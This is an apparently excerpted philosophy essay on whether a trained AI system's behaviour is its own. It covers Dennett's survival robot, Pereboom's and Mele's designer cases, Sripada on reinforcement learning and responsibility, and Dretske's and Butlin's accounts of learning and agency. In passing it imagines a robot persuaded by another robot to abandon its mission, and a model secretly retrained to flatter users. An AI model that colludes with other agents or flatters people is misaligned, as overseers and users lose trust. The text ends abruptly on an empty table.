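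He later made the same point about design. If God had made us and earlier events determined everything we did, we would be like the automata of Jacques de Vaucanson, who exhibited a mechanical flute player and duck in Paris in the 1730s. Self-awareness would make us thinking automata, but we would be mistaken to think we were free.

Kant believed people escape this because, as they are in themselves, they don't exist in time, so the past can't determine them. He thought we know we are free because we know we ought to act morally. A thief knows he ought to have left the purse alone, so he knows he could have. Few philosophers now accept this account of how a person could be outside time.

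The turnspit shows that a cause inside a machine doesn't prove the machine is free, since somebody may have put it there. But without Kant's solution, the same reasoning applies to people. Hauser argues in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that if we are free even though physical causes determine what we do, computers might be free too. If freedom instead requires some randomness among subatomic particles, computers might still qualify, since they are made of the same particles.

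The example is also a little unfair, because a turnspit lacks much more than freedom from the past. It goes on turning when the meat has burned or when there is no meat. A cook who turned the spit by hand would notice the smoke and stop. Kant could say that the cook's turning is no freer than the machine's if earlier events determined both. But the cook's turning depends on what she notices and wants, which gives her a claim to her behaviour that the turnspit doesn't have to its own.

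### Borrowed purposes

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in a 1987 essay that if a designed machine's purposes aren't really its own, then our purposes aren't really our own either. The essay is mainly about how thoughts get their meaning, but its argument covers purposes too.

He starts with a simple machine that almost everyone agrees about. A coin detector in an American vending machine accepts quarters. Accepting a metal slug is a mistake only because its owners want it to detect quarters. Suppose somebody ships it to Panama, where for years standard machines couldn't tell the quarter-balboa from an American quarter. Its job is now to accept quarter-balboas, so accepting an American quarter is a mistake, even though nothing inside the detector has changed. Its success depends entirely on what people use it for, so its purpose is borrowed from them.

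Dennett then describes a far more capable machine. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need energy and protection for about four hundred years, and you can't count on your descendants to look after it. Even in a well-chosen place, a fixed capsule couldn't move if somebody decided to build a motorway there, so you put it inside a giant robot that can look for energy and get out of danger.

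You will be asleep, so the robot must make its own plans. If other people have had the same idea, it will have to compete with their robots for fuel or form alliances with them. It will set itself intermediate goals, some of which may take a century to reach. It may also go badly wrong from your point of view, for example if another robot persuades it to abandon its mission for a different cause.

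Most people who think that the coin detector's purposes are borrowed will say the same of this robot, since you built it only to keep yourself alive. Dennett's reply is that the story is also about us. The biologist Richard Dawkins described organisms as survival machines for their genes. Genes can't perceive danger or make plans, but over millions of years natural selection has built bodies and brains that do these things and so help the genes to survive. The argument then runs:

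1. If the robot's purposes are borrowed because something designed it to serve an end other than its own, then the purposes of anything else designed in this way are borrowed too.
2. Natural selection designed us in this way, to preserve our genes.
3. So if the robot's purposes are borrowed from its maker, ours are borrowed from natural selection.

Dennett accepts that our purposes are borrowed but doesn't think this makes them unreal. A woman who wants to finish her novel really does want to, even if she can want things only because brains like hers helped her ancestors reproduce. By the same reasoning, the robot's purposes could be borrowed and still be real. The argument removes one reason to deny that a robot has purposes as real as hers, namely that somebody designed it for their own ends, but it doesn't show that any robot has such purposes.

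A natural reply is that our purposes are original while the robot's are borrowed. The robot got its purposes from its maker, who wanted to survive until 2401. We can't have got ours from natural selection, because it has no purposes and is just what happens when some organisms leave more descendants than others.

Dennett agrees that natural selection has no mind or foresight, but he thinks it still favours things for reasons, even though nobody thought of those reasons. Hearts spread because they pump blood, not because they thump, so we can say that a heart is for pumping. He thinks this is all the design his argument needs.

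The reply shows that "borrowed" is a misleading word for what we got from evolution, but it doesn't help the critic of machines much. If human purposes arose from a process that had none, then purposes can begin in a new kind of thing when it is organised in the right way, without being handed down by somebody who already has them. The critic would then have to explain why they could begin in an animal but not in a robot, and pointing out that the robot's maker also had purposes doesn't explain this. A violinist may raise her son to love music because she wants company in the evenings, and he can still come to love it himself.

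Suppose also that the capsule fails in 2150 and the sleeper dies. The robot doesn't detect this, so it goes on finding fuel and avoiding floods for another 251 years. It no longer serves anybody's purposes, but to predict where it will go next, we would still have to know what it is looking for. It looks for fuel because its maker built it to, somewhat as a duck looks for pondweed because it evolved to.

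### A designer or blind causes?

The robot's maker didn't know what it would do in any particular year. It might matter more if a designer had arranged one specific action. Several philosophers have described such cases, usually to argue about whether people can be morally responsible if earlier events determine what they do.

Derk Pereboom's best-known version, in *Living Without Free Will* (2001), has four cases that differ only in the source of Professor Plum's selfishness. In each, Plum kills Ms White for his own advantage. He thinks about it first, has no irresistible urge to do it, and could have responded to some reasons against it, such as a high risk of getting caught.

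| Case | Why Plum reasons selfishly | Did anyone design him? | Does anyone intervene as he decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists control his brain states from a distance | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life | Yes | No |
| 3 | His family and community trained him strictly as a child | Partly | No |
| 4 | Ordinary causes, which fully determine what he does | No | No |

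Pereboom thinks Plum clearly isn't morally responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next is large enough to make him responsible. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either. If Pereboom is right, blind causes rule out responsibility just as a designer does.

Someone who is sure that an ordinary selfish murderer is responsible can also run the argument in reverse, starting with the fourth case. Pereboom's claim that the differences between the cases don't matter then supports holding Plum responsible in the second.

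But the first two cases do seem to differ in an important way. In the first, the neuroscientists can change Plum's reasoning whenever they like. If he began to feel pity for White, they could remove it, so the outcome depends on what they want at the time. In the second, they finished decades ago, and nobody would interfere if Plum felt pity now. The first case resembles a robot that an operator steers by joystick, and the second resembles a robot that its makers have sent out to work alone.

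Alfred Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006) isolates the designer's role more neatly. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Earlier events determine everything that happens, and she knows the laws of nature and the exact state of the universe. She assembles a fertilised egg, atom by atom, that she knows will grow into a man called Ernie. Thirty years later, Ernie will think carefully, decide on an action and perform it, bringing about the event she wanted. She never interferes with him in between.

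Many people feel that Ernie isn't free, because the goddess Diana planned what he would do. But if there had been no Diana, and the same atoms had come together by an ordinary conception, Ernie's body, upbringing, thoughts and decision would all have been exactly the same. It is hard to see how Diana's plan, which never affected him after the first moment, could make the action less his. One can conclude either that neither Ernie owns his action or that both do. Mele doesn't take a side on whether freedom is possible in a world like Ernie's.

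If Ernie's action was a murder, Diana has something to answer for as his designer, whereas a random arrangement of atoms would not. This may partly explain our reaction, because we tend to blame Ernie less once we have found somebody else to blame. But blaming one person doesn't have to mean blaming another less. If a woman pays a man to burn down her shop, he still lit the fire, even though she planned it.

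Another of Mele's examples, from *Autonomous Agents* (1995), bears on how machines get their values. Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because she has come to value hard work. Beth is just as talented but has a more relaxed life, and their dean would like more publications from her. He hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth the same values as Ann. She wakes up wanting to work all day, and thoroughly approves of wanting to. Mele thinks Ann's devotion to work is her own and Beth's isn't, even though they now have the same values.

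Beth's case seems wrong because somebody overrode the values she already had without giving her a chance to consider the change. A neural network's first training doesn't do this, because the network starts with more or less random weights and has no values to override. Later retraining is a closer comparison. If a company had a model that reliably pointed out mistakes in users' work, and secretly retrained it to flatter them because flattery sold better, people might fairly say that the company was speaking through the model. But the company chose the original behaviour too, so the example only helps if the model already had something that deserved to be called its values.

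### Tact and cheese

Diana knew exactly what Ernie would do. A programmer who writes a rule by hand is in a similar position, at least when the rule is simple. If the rule makes a chatbot reply "Lovely to hear from you!" whenever a user says hello, the programmer chose both the occasion and the words. The greeting is the programmer's, much as the words on a birthday card belong to whoever wrote them.

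Suppose developers want a language model to be tactful when it criticises people's writing. They can recognise tact, but they can't write a rule for it. A rule such as "start with a compliment" would be insulting when somebody submits a suicide note or a eulogy. So they train the model with examples and scores. A year later a man submits a poem about his late wife, and the model suggests cutting the last verse because the one before it is already a good ending.

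The developers aimed at tact, and they deserve credit if they achieved it. But they had never seen the poem, so they had no view about its last verse, and they couldn't have worked out the suggestion from what they knew about tact. Similarly, if a mother brings up her son to be honest and he reports his employer for fraud at the age of forty, the report is his act, not hers.

The developers have a weaker claim to have authored the suggestion because they couldn't specify it, but that doesn't make it the model's own. A cheesemaker also aims at a flavour that she can recognise but couldn't put into a formula, and although bacteria produce much of that flavour, nobody thinks it is the cheese's own achievement.

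Any case for calling the suggestion the model's own must rest on how the model produced it. The suggestion depended on what was in the poem, whereas a cheese gets its flavour without responding to anything about the person who will eat it. If the last verse had added something new, a good model would have left it alone. The same kind of sensitivity makes the cook's turning more her own than the turnspit's. The son could also come to think that his mother was wrong about honesty and stop valuing it. It is harder to say whether a trained system could do anything similar.

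### Cheese, grapes and blame

Chandra Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* (2026), argues that a system built on reinforcement learning couldn't shape its own aims, or at least not the most basic ones. He concludes that no such system can be morally responsible for what it does, meaning that praising, blaming or punishing it would be inappropriate.

A reinforcement learner has a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. From experience it learns the value of each action it could take:

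value of an action = expected total of the rewards that follow it

Suppose an agent earns 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes, in a maze where the left turn leads to cheese and the right turn to grapes. At first the agent doesn't know this and may go either way. Once it has learned that left is worth 10 and right 0, it goes left. It might still end up with grapes by accident, or because somebody has moved the food without its knowledge. But Sripada argues that it can't choose grapes over cheese knowingly and competently, meaning with accurate values and without a slip.

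The agent also cannot learn to prefer grapes. Learning changes the values of actions to fit the rewards, and the reward function is the standard for whether the agent has improved. Similarly, gradient descent moved the tripling machine's weight to fit its target of 6, but could not have changed that target. A designer or biology must supply the reward function in advance.

If we replace cheese with something cruel and grapes with something kind, this agent can't knowingly and competently do the kind thing, and it can't learn a different standard. Sripada therefore thinks it would be wrong to hold the agent morally responsible for its cruelty. He points out that his argument, unlike some older ones, doesn't rely on claims about determinism or the distant past.

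He considers several ways of rescuing the agent:

- **A larger world.** Giving it millions of situations and sophisticated plans leaves the reward function as fixed as before.
- **Randomness.** If it sometimes picks the other action by chance, it becomes less predictable but no more responsible.
- **Learning what to reward.** It could choose among reward functions, but it would need a higher-order reward function to choose by, and somebody would have to supply that one.
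- **A moral target.** Its designers could reward it for doing whatever morality requires and let it work out the details. But another agent might start with a reward for doing whatever serves its selfish interests. It could follow a moral argument perfectly well, and the conclusion would have no hold on it.

One proposal compares aims with beliefs. Two people who start with different opinions about whether a coin is biased will come to agree if they see enough tosses, provided neither was completely certain at the start. Agents with different rewards might likewise come to share aims, given enough experience. Sripada replies that opinions about the coin correspond instead to the learned values of actions, which do change. The reward function corresponds to the standard of accuracy by which we judge opinions, and coin tosses don't change that standard.

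Sripada accepts that his conclusion may apply to us. Several scientists and philosophers think that human decisions are based on reinforcement learning, and if they are right, nobody is truly responsible for anything. He regards whether they are right as an open empirical question. He also accepts that people's rewards are more flexible than cheese and grapes. No one is born caring about the Detroit Lions, but a boy may be born ready to enjoy athletic displays and his father's company, and so become attached to the team. Only the basis on which he forms such attachments is fixed in advance.

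One can accept most of this and still resist the step to responsibility. Many people think a man clearly deserves blame if he has never cared about anyone but himself and no argument could move him. They don't think the depth of his selfishness excuses him. Sripada can reply that they would excuse him if they saw that something else had fixed his basic aims, but people disagree about exactly this in Plum's case.

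The argument is also difficult to apply to language models. Sripada treats the reward function as capturing the agent's aims. But a language model usually receives rewards only in training, and its behaviour once deployed may differ from what the rewards were meant to encourage. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet couples knowingly and competently use contraception because they want other things. Similarly, a model whose training rewarded pleasing answers might end up caring about pleasing people, about accuracy, or about nothing at all. Its training explains how it came to be as it is, but doesn't guarantee that it seeks high reward.

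Even if Sripada is right, his conclusion is about responsibility and leaves open who or what performed the action. A two-year-old who throws a cup across the room isn't morally responsible for breaking it, but she did throw it. Likewise, the agent in the maze may deserve neither praise nor blame and still be what found the cheese.

### Who pays?

People sometimes try to settle whose behaviour it is by asking who would have to pay if something went wrong. When a delivery robot knocks over a cyclist, the victim will sue a company, so it can seem that the company, not the robot, knocked him over.

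But courts often make people pay for things they didn't do. An employer may have to pay when her driver hits a parked car on his rounds, even though she was in her office at the time. In many places a dog's owner must pay for a bite even if he took every reasonable precaution, but people still attribute the bite to the dog. Lawmakers want such rules to compensate injured people and to give whoever profits from a risky activity a reason to make it safer.

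These reasons apply to a company that deploys an AI system whether the system is more like a snare or an employee. The company would be liable even if the system were the author of its behaviour, so holding the company liable doesn't imply that the system did nothing itself. A legal penalty also doesn't imply that the thing penalised was an author. Until 1846 the English Crown could confiscate a cart that had run over and killed a man, even though the cart had only rolled where the horse and the road took it.

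## Does having learned make behaviour the system's own?

Fred Dretske thought that agency depends on whether a system's own past experience explains why it now responds to the world as it does. A rat meets this condition if it turns left in a maze because it turned left yesterday and found food. A cart doesn't, because the horse and the road determine where it goes, whatever happened to it before. If Dretske was right, the behaviour of a machine that has learned could be its own in a way that a programmed machine's can't be, even if others built it and supply its power.

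### Moving a paw

Dretske started from a puzzle about people. In an example from his book *Explaining Behavior* (1988), a man gets up from his chair and walks into the kitchen. He would say he went because he wanted a drink and thought there was a beer in the fridge. But his legs moved because his nervous system sent electrical impulses to his muscles, and a neuroscientist might one day trace all of those impulses without mentioning what he wanted or thought. His reasons would then seem to have nothing left to explain.

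Dretske's solution begins by distinguishing behaviour from movement. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) illustrates the difference with a rat. If you pick up the rat's paw and move it, the rat hasn't done anything. When the rat presses a lever, its paw may follow the same path, but the main cause is inside the rat. Dretske therefore treats behaviour as the whole process in which an internal state, C, causes a movement, M, and the movement as only the end of that process.

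By this standard, behaviour easily counts as a system's own. A metal strip inside a thermostat bends and switches on the furnace, so switching on the furnace is something the thermostat does. Dretske thought that action required much more than this. To say what else it required, he distinguished two ways of explaining why C causes M.

### Triggering and structuring causes

Lockery and Stich explain what Dretske meant by a triggering cause with the example of a garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The triggering cause is the rise in temperature, which bends the strip in a thermostat on the wall. The strip closes a circuit, and the current starts the motor.

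You would probably still want to know why anyone had connected a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps your friend found that opening the door cools the house, wanted the dog to be able to get out in hot weather, or did it as a joke. Whatever led to this wiring is the structuring cause. It explains why a warm day opens the garage door in this house but not in most others.

The same distinction applies to computers. Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, says that moving a mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the computer's hardware and programming are the structuring causes. With a language model, the user's message is the trigger, and training is a large part of the structuring cause.

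Dretske used the distinction to find a role for the man's reasons. Nerve impulses trigger his leg movements, but his thoughts could still help explain why his nervous system is arranged so that those impulses take him to the kitchen. This works only if the meaning of an internal state helps explain how that state came to control a movement.

### How a state gets a job

The simplest kind of meaning in Dretske's theory is indication. A wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew vigorously in its fifth year, and in a dry region it may also indicate that the year was wet. The ring carries this information whether or not anybody looks at it. But indication can't be mistaken. If the year was dry and the tree grew well for some other reason, the ring didn't indicate a wet year.

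To explain how thoughts can be mistaken, Dretske proposed that a state represents something when it has the *function* of indicating it, since a thing can fail to perform its function. The strip in a thermostat has the function of indicating temperature because an engineer gave it that function. Dretske argued that a state can acquire such a function without an engineer, through conditioning.

A rat is in a box with a light and a lever, and pressing the lever produces food only when the light is on. Some state of the rat's visual system already indicates that the light is on, but at first this state doesn't affect whether the rat presses the lever. Then the rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and gets food. After enough repetitions, the visual state comes to cause pressing. The rat has other states that indicate sounds and smells, but they don't come to cause pressing, because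 the food doesn't depend on what they indicate.

Dretske says that the visual state comes to cause the movement because it indicates the light, and that it so acquires the function of indicating the light. From then on it represents the light, and it can do so wrongly, for example if an experimenter produces the same state by stimulating the rat's brain in the dark. He counts the state as a belief, or at least the beginnings of one. Ludwig (1993) explains in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* that Dretske also identifies the rat's desire for food with its tendency to form connections that lead to food.

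Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, reduces the theory to three conditions. A type of output is an action only if:

1. an internal state of the system correlates with some feature of the world;
2. the system learns to produce that output when it is in that state;
3. it learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

One example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when it sees a red pellet. As it explores, the bird pecks at various things, finds that the red pellets taste good, and comes to peck when it is in that state. It learns this because the state occurs when red pellets are present. If the state had occurred just as often in front of gravel, pecking would seldom have brought food, and the connection between the state and pecking probably wouldn't have formed. The bird therefore meets all three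 conditions, and eating a red pellet is something it does because of what it "thinks" is there.

A thermostat meets only the first condition. The bend of its metal strip correlates with temperature, but the thermostat never learned to switch on a furnace. The correlation explains the wiring only because the engineer knew about it and used it.

Dretske also discusses the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Something in the plant must track the season and cause the change. But no individual gilia learned to do this, so by Dretske's standard the plant isn't acting either.

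### Independence from the designer

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig similarly say in their standard AI textbook that a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on its own perceptions and learning. This definition makes autonomy a matter of degree, and it doesn't depend on where the system gets its power. The tripling machine whose programmer wrote w = 3 had no autonomy. The trained one had some, because its builder decided that it should multiply but it learned its weight. Samuel's checkers program likewise relied on him for its terms but learned their weights.

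Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* combines this definition with the older idea that an autonomous system starts its own behaviour. A system is minimally autonomous if it can do this. Animals can, but ChatGPT can't, because it runs only when prompted. A system is highly autonomous if it also relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge. Cats are highly autonomous, since their behaviour isn't stereotyped and they acquire new preferences during their lives.

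This ranking fits language models poorly, because they may have learned nearly everything they can do and still act only when prompted. Such a model meets Dung's requirements for high autonomy, except that it lacks minimal autonomy. It seems better to treat initiative and independence from the designer as separate properties than as two levels of the same property.

### Why Dretske denied that intelligence could be artificial

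In a 1985 lecture, Dretske put machines on the wrong side of a sharp line, along with dogs, even though the views described above seem sympathetic to learning machines. Beckermann's *Bedeutungsverstehen als Kennzeichen des Mentalen*, a German paper on whether understanding meaning is the mark of the mental, examines the lecture closely.

Dretske's main example was a police dog that wags its tail when it smells marijuana. A brain state that indicates marijuana is nearby causes the wagging, but Dretske said that what the state means plays no part in explaining why the tail moves. Similarly, a vending machine responds to a coin's size and shape, not its value. When the dog's handler smells marijuana and wags a finger, however, Dretske thought the finger moves because of what the handler's internal state means.

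He then had to explain how a meaning could cause anything. His example was a doorbell. Its ringing correlates with visitors, so it means that somebody is at the door. A person who has experienced this correlation learns to respond differently to the sound, so the correlation has affected what the person does. Beckermann replies that the same is true of a dog, Hasso. If Hasso's owner always rings a bell when there is food in the kitchen, Hasso will learn to run there at the sound. So either Hasso responds to meaning too, or the person who hears the doorbell doesn't.

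The reply seems right, and by 1988 Dretske had made a rat in a box his central example. He had therefore moved the line between people and other animals, but he still excluded machines. In a 1993 article he argued that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to be a product of learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had mentioned learning in neural networks in his own 1988 book.

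The claim makes more sense if "artificial" describes the intelligence and not the machine. Engineers can build a machine that can learn, but if it becomes intelligent by learning, they haven't manufactured its intelligence. Dretske had said something like this in a letter to Daniel Dennett. He thought that people could create an artefact that later acquired meanings of its own, but not one that had them when it was created. On this reading, a trained network is the sort of machine Dretske allowed for.

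*Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), a commentary published with Dretske's article, questions even this restriction. It distinguishes between a system acquiring a new internal state and an existing state becoming a representation. Engineers could build in states that don't yet represent anything but are "destined" to acquire particular meanings once the machine starts interacting with the world.

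Suppose an engineer builds a mechanical bird with a detector for red pellets and connects the detector to the beak. On its first day, the bird pecks at red pellets only because the engineer wired it that way. But the bird can learn, and it would break the connection if pecking weren't rewarded. Pecking is rewarded, so the connection stays. After a week, the bird's own experience is part of the reason its detector still controls its beak, and one could say the detector's state now represents red pellets.

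If so, the engineer decided in advance what the bird would think and do, yet the bird still meets something close to Dretske's conditions. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that learning will free a machine from its designer. The bird does the same thing on the eighth day as on the first, and it would be strange if a week of uneventful pecking had made the behaviour the bird's own rather than the engineer's. The week did show that the bird would have stopped if the world had been different, but perhaps this was already true on the first day.

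### Pandas and Atari games

Butlin objects instead that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that helped start the current era of AI. It learned to sort images into 1,000 categories through supervised learning.

After some of this training, a particular pattern of activity in the network might correlate with pictures of pandas. The network learns to output "panda" in response to this pattern because the pattern goes with pandas, since training tends to preserve weights that produce correct labels. AlexNet therefore satisfies all three conditions. But Butlin thinks it clearly isn't an agent, because it doesn't pursue any goal. It performs the function of classifying images, just as a heart performs that of pumping blood, and a heart isn't an agent.

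A follower of Dretske could accept that AlexNet performs very simple actions. But Butlin points to a real difference between AlexNet and a creature that is trying to get something. If AlexNet labels a panda as a sofa, this doesn't change which picture it gets next. Because its outputs don't affect its later inputs, it can't learn to produce an output for the sake of what follows.

His contrasting example is DQN, a system that learned in the 2010s to play Atari video games at a human level. It received the pixels on the screen and the score, and as it played it improved its estimates of each action's value, the total reward likely to follow. The method, Q-learning, uses this rule:

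error = reward + discount × (value of the best next action) − (current value)

new value = current value + step size × error

The discount is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

Suppose an agent in a game can take either a coin worth 3 points, which ends the round, or a key worth nothing. It currently values taking the key at 2. It takes the key, earns 0, and finds itself in front of a chest, which it has already learned to value opening at 10. If the discount is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1, then:

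error = 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7

new value = 2 + 0.1 × 7 = 2.7

The agent earned nothing by taking the key, yet it now values the key more because of where the key led. If opening the chest keeps its value of 10, the next few attempts go like this:

| Attempt | Value of taking the key before | Error | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 5.67 | about 3.90 |

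After the second attempt, the agent values the key above the 3-point coin, so it will now usually give up an immediate reward to get a better one later. The program had to try lower-valued actions occasionally, or the agent might never have touched the key. The action that leads to the key will then gain value too, and credit for the treasure will gradually pass back along the whole route.

Unlike the tripling machine's target, the target here depends on what the agent's own action made possible.

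Butlin concludes that a system is an agent only if it learns to select outputs through a process that is sensitive to their instrumental value, which is roughly their usefulness for getting something later. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and it must work to improve some kind of feedback over a whole series of interactions. He applies this to a range of cases, including these:

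| System | Did it learn? | Did its learning respond to the later effects of its outputs? | Is it an agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot with a program for crossing one particular maze | No | No, the programmer worked out the route | No |
| AlexNet | Yes | No, its labels don't affect the next image | No |
| Program that finds which slot machine pays best | Yes | No, its choices leave the machines as they were | No |
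| Network that learned to copy another system's moves in a game | Yes | No, only the other system's learning did | No |
| DQN | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The maze robot shows why Butlin still thinks learning is needed. Each of its turns helps it reach the exit, but the robot didn't learn this. In Russell and Norvig's terms, it relies entirely on its designer's knowledge.

He also suggests why goals belong to a whole system. A part can have a function because of its past effects, as a heart does, and so can a set of weights that training kept because it produced good outputs. But to explain why DQN moves left, we may have to mention the points that moving left makes available ten moves later. Only the whole system plays through those ten moves, so the goal of getting the points belongs to the system, not to any part.

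This is a more definite answer than Harry Frankfurt gave to the question of when a system, rather than just a mechanism in it, guides what happens. But it doesn't answer Sripada's point that a reinforcement learner can't change its most basic aims, so at most learning makes the system's choice of means its own.

### Models that learned in two ways

Butlin argued in 2022 that a language model isn't an agent if its only training was to predict the next word. When people use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its input, so an ability to prepare for later words would be useful. But the model couldn't learn this in training, because its guesses had no effect on what came next.

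Most current models have also had reinforcement learning. Butlin mentions an early example, InstructGPT, which developers trained on human judgements of its replies. Whether this training is enough for agency depends on what counts as one output. If the whole reply is one output, the model replies, gets a score and moves on to an unrelated prompt. This is like choosing among slot machines, which Butlin says is not enough. If each word is an output, the early words of a joke affect what the model can write later, and the score arrives only after the punchline. The model could then learn to choose early words for their later effects.

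It would be unsatisfying if a model's agency depended on how we divided up its text, but this problem mostly disappears when developers train models on tasks with many steps. A model may edit a program, run it, read the error message and try again, receiving a score only at the end. Its actions then change what it encounters next, however we count its outputs. Running a test, like taking the key, earns nothing by itself but may lead to something that does.

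Still, a model trained by both imitation and reinforcement learning could have learned the same habit either way. When a model investigating a slow website writes that it will check the server's records first, it may be imitating programmers in its training text. Those programmers checked the records because it was useful, but by Butlin's standard, imitating them doesn't make the model an agent, any more than copying good moves does. Or reinforcement learning may have strengthened the habit because checking led to better results in the model's own training.

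Usually both kinds of training will be part of the explanation. Butlin says that systems become agents gradually as learning of the right kind comes to explain more of their outputs, so one could try to measure how much each kind contributed. If a model checked the records just as often before its reinforcement learning as after, that training probably doesn't explain the habit. If it hardly ever checked before and nearly always does now, the case for calling the checking its own action is much stronger. The same model might therefore be an agent when it decides to run a test but not when it spells "database" correctly.

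### Does meaning do any of the work?

Dretske wanted to show that what an animal thinks helps explain what it does. Many critics have replied that something else explains the behaviour in his own examples.

Beckermann returns to Hasso and the bell. Suppose the owner starts ringing the bell only when it rains. The bell now means rain, but at the next ring Hasso will still run to the kitchen, and may be surprised to find no food. If changing the meaning makes no difference to what the dog does, the meaning apparently wasn't what made him run.

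Dretske's distinction between causes provides a partial answer. The bell's earlier connection with food built Hasso's habit, and what the owner decides today can't change that. If the bell goes on meaning rain, Hasso will eventually stop running to the kitchen. But Ludwig objects to the answer's reliance on what the bell *used to* indicate. On Dretske's theory, a state doesn't have the function of indicating food until it has already come to control the dog's movement, so having that function can't explain how the state gained control.

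Frank Hofmann and Peter Schulte go further, arguing that the real structuring cause is just the fact that certain things occurred together, not the information a state carries. The correlation between the bird's visual state and red pellets is a general fact that covers pellets the bird has never seen, but only the pellets it encountered can have affected its brain. If the state and the pellets had coincided forty times by chance, the bird would have learned just as well.

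These are serious objections to Dretske's account of how thoughts cause behaviour. They are weaker objections to the idea that learning makes behaviour a system's own, because the bird still got its habit from forty coincidences in its own life, not from an engineer's wiring. For this purpose, it hardly matters whether we call them meaning, information or coincidence.

Another complaint, which *Can mental representations be triggering causes?* (2003) describes as widespread, is that Dretske explains why a type of state leads to a type of movement, but not what meaning contributes each time. This is a problem for any appeal to history. Past pellets explain why the bird pecks at red things in general, but we may also want to know what the bird is doing as it pecks at this one.

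Ludwig also points out that a belief doesn't lead to any fixed behaviour. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may do nothing, insult you back, hit you or plot against you, depending on what else I believe and want. Dretske's rat has a state that came to cause one movement through learning, which is a poor model of belief. Lockery and Stich similarly think that Dretske's idea of representation leaves out essential features of human thought, though it fits conditioning in animals and what biologists know about how conditioning works.

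Some machines already have the flexibility that the rat in the example lacks. Butlin describes R-Max, a program that keeps one table of what tends to follow each action and another of how rewarding each situation is. It chooses actions by looking several steps ahead. If it has learned that the key opens the chest, it will take the key when the chest contains treasure and leave it when the chest contains a snake. What it has learned about the key isn't tied to any one movement. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that systems that look ahead in this way may reasonably count as acting for reasons. Dung sets a higher standard, under which a system may also need to be able to reflect on its reasons and reject them. Many animals would probably not meet it.

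### Learning, evolution and design

Dennett asked why it should matter whether learning, rather than evolution or design, connected a state to a movement. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to push other eggs out of the nest. No cuckoo learns to do this, but natural selection favoured it because the eggs would hatch into rivals for food. Selection connected the feel of an egg to pushing because of what that feeling indicates. Dennett argued that if trial and error in one bird's life can give its states a meaning, trial and error over the life of a species should too.

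Dretske accepted that his view left no room for innate beliefs. One could defend him by saying that thermostats and plants would be agents if learning weren't required, but Butlin admits that this simple reply is unsatisfying. Dretske's defenders want to exclude them, but that doesn't explain why learning should be the test. Requiring learning also seems to give the wrong answer about newborn animals. A newborn foal gets to its feet without anyone lifting it. Dretske could say that the foal is behaving, because the cause is inside it, but isn't yet acting on a thought. This may be true, but then behaviour can be an animal's own, in an important sense, before the animal has learned anything.

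There are two better reasons to think that learning matters. One is that it links behaviour to the individual's own past. The cuckoo pushes out eggs because of what happened to other cuckoos, whereas the bird in Butlin's example pecks at red pellets because of what happened to it. Dung similarly discounts built-in behaviour on the grounds that its designer still largely controls it.

The other reason is that a learner can correct itself. If the red pellets start to taste bitter, the bird will stop eating them. A thermostat connected to the wrong device will keep operating it until somebody changes the wiring, and a gilia can't adjust its timetable to an unusual summer. On this view, learning matters because it makes a system's behaviour depend on how things turn out for it.

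Both reasons apply to most animals, since an animal that has learned can usually learn more. Only one applies to a language model with fixed weights. Its behaviour has the right kind of history, but its weights won't change to correct a habit from training that starts to fail. Butlin considers both approaches and prefers the historical one. He thinks whether an output is an action depends on how it came about, so a system that learned in the right way remains an agent after its developers stop training it.

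This is plausible for any habit that still works. A pianist who lost the ability to learn new pieces would still be playing the old ones herself. But if behaviour is a system's own only when the system can correct it, the case for a fixed model is much weaker, except for what it can adjust within a conversation. An agent that drops a theory about a database because a test contradicted it is correcting itself, even though its weights stay the same.

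Jerry Fodor had a related objection to Dretske. If a state gets its meaning during a learning period and can be wrong only afterwards, that period must end at a particular moment, and Fodor asked whether somebody blows a whistle. The developers of a language model more or less do this when they fix the weights. But this doesn't really help Dretske, because the network could presumably misclassify a panda long before then. It is easier to accept that there is no exact moment of change, as Butlin does about the beginning of agency.

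### A copied network and Swampman

If a system's history determines whether its behaviour is its own, it matters which system has that history. Suppose a company trains a network for three months, copies its weights to a second computer, and wipes the first. The copy responds to every input as the original would have, but the copy itself was never trained. Most deployed models are in roughly this position, like the pocket device that received the tripling machine's finished weight.

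Butlin says his claims about agency apply to particular running systems, not to the algorithms they run. In one place he says the system itself must have undergone the learning, which would seem to rule out the copy. But his official definition requires only that outputs result from a process that includes learning. The copy meets this requirement, because it would now behave differently if the original's training had gone differently.

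The looser version is more reasonable. Your heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection worked on your ancestors' hearts, although it never worked on yours. Your genes carried the result of that selection to you. Similarly, copying the weights carries the result of training to the new computer. The copy's behaviour therefore still comes from learning, even though the copy itself hasn't learned anything.

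Donald Davidson's Swampman has no such link to the past. In 1987 Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys his body as he stands nearby and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house and seems to recognise his friends. Davidson denied that Swampman could mean anything by its words, or recognise anybody, since it had never met them.

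| Case | Did it go through the learning? | Does its behaviour come from learning? | Can it still learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
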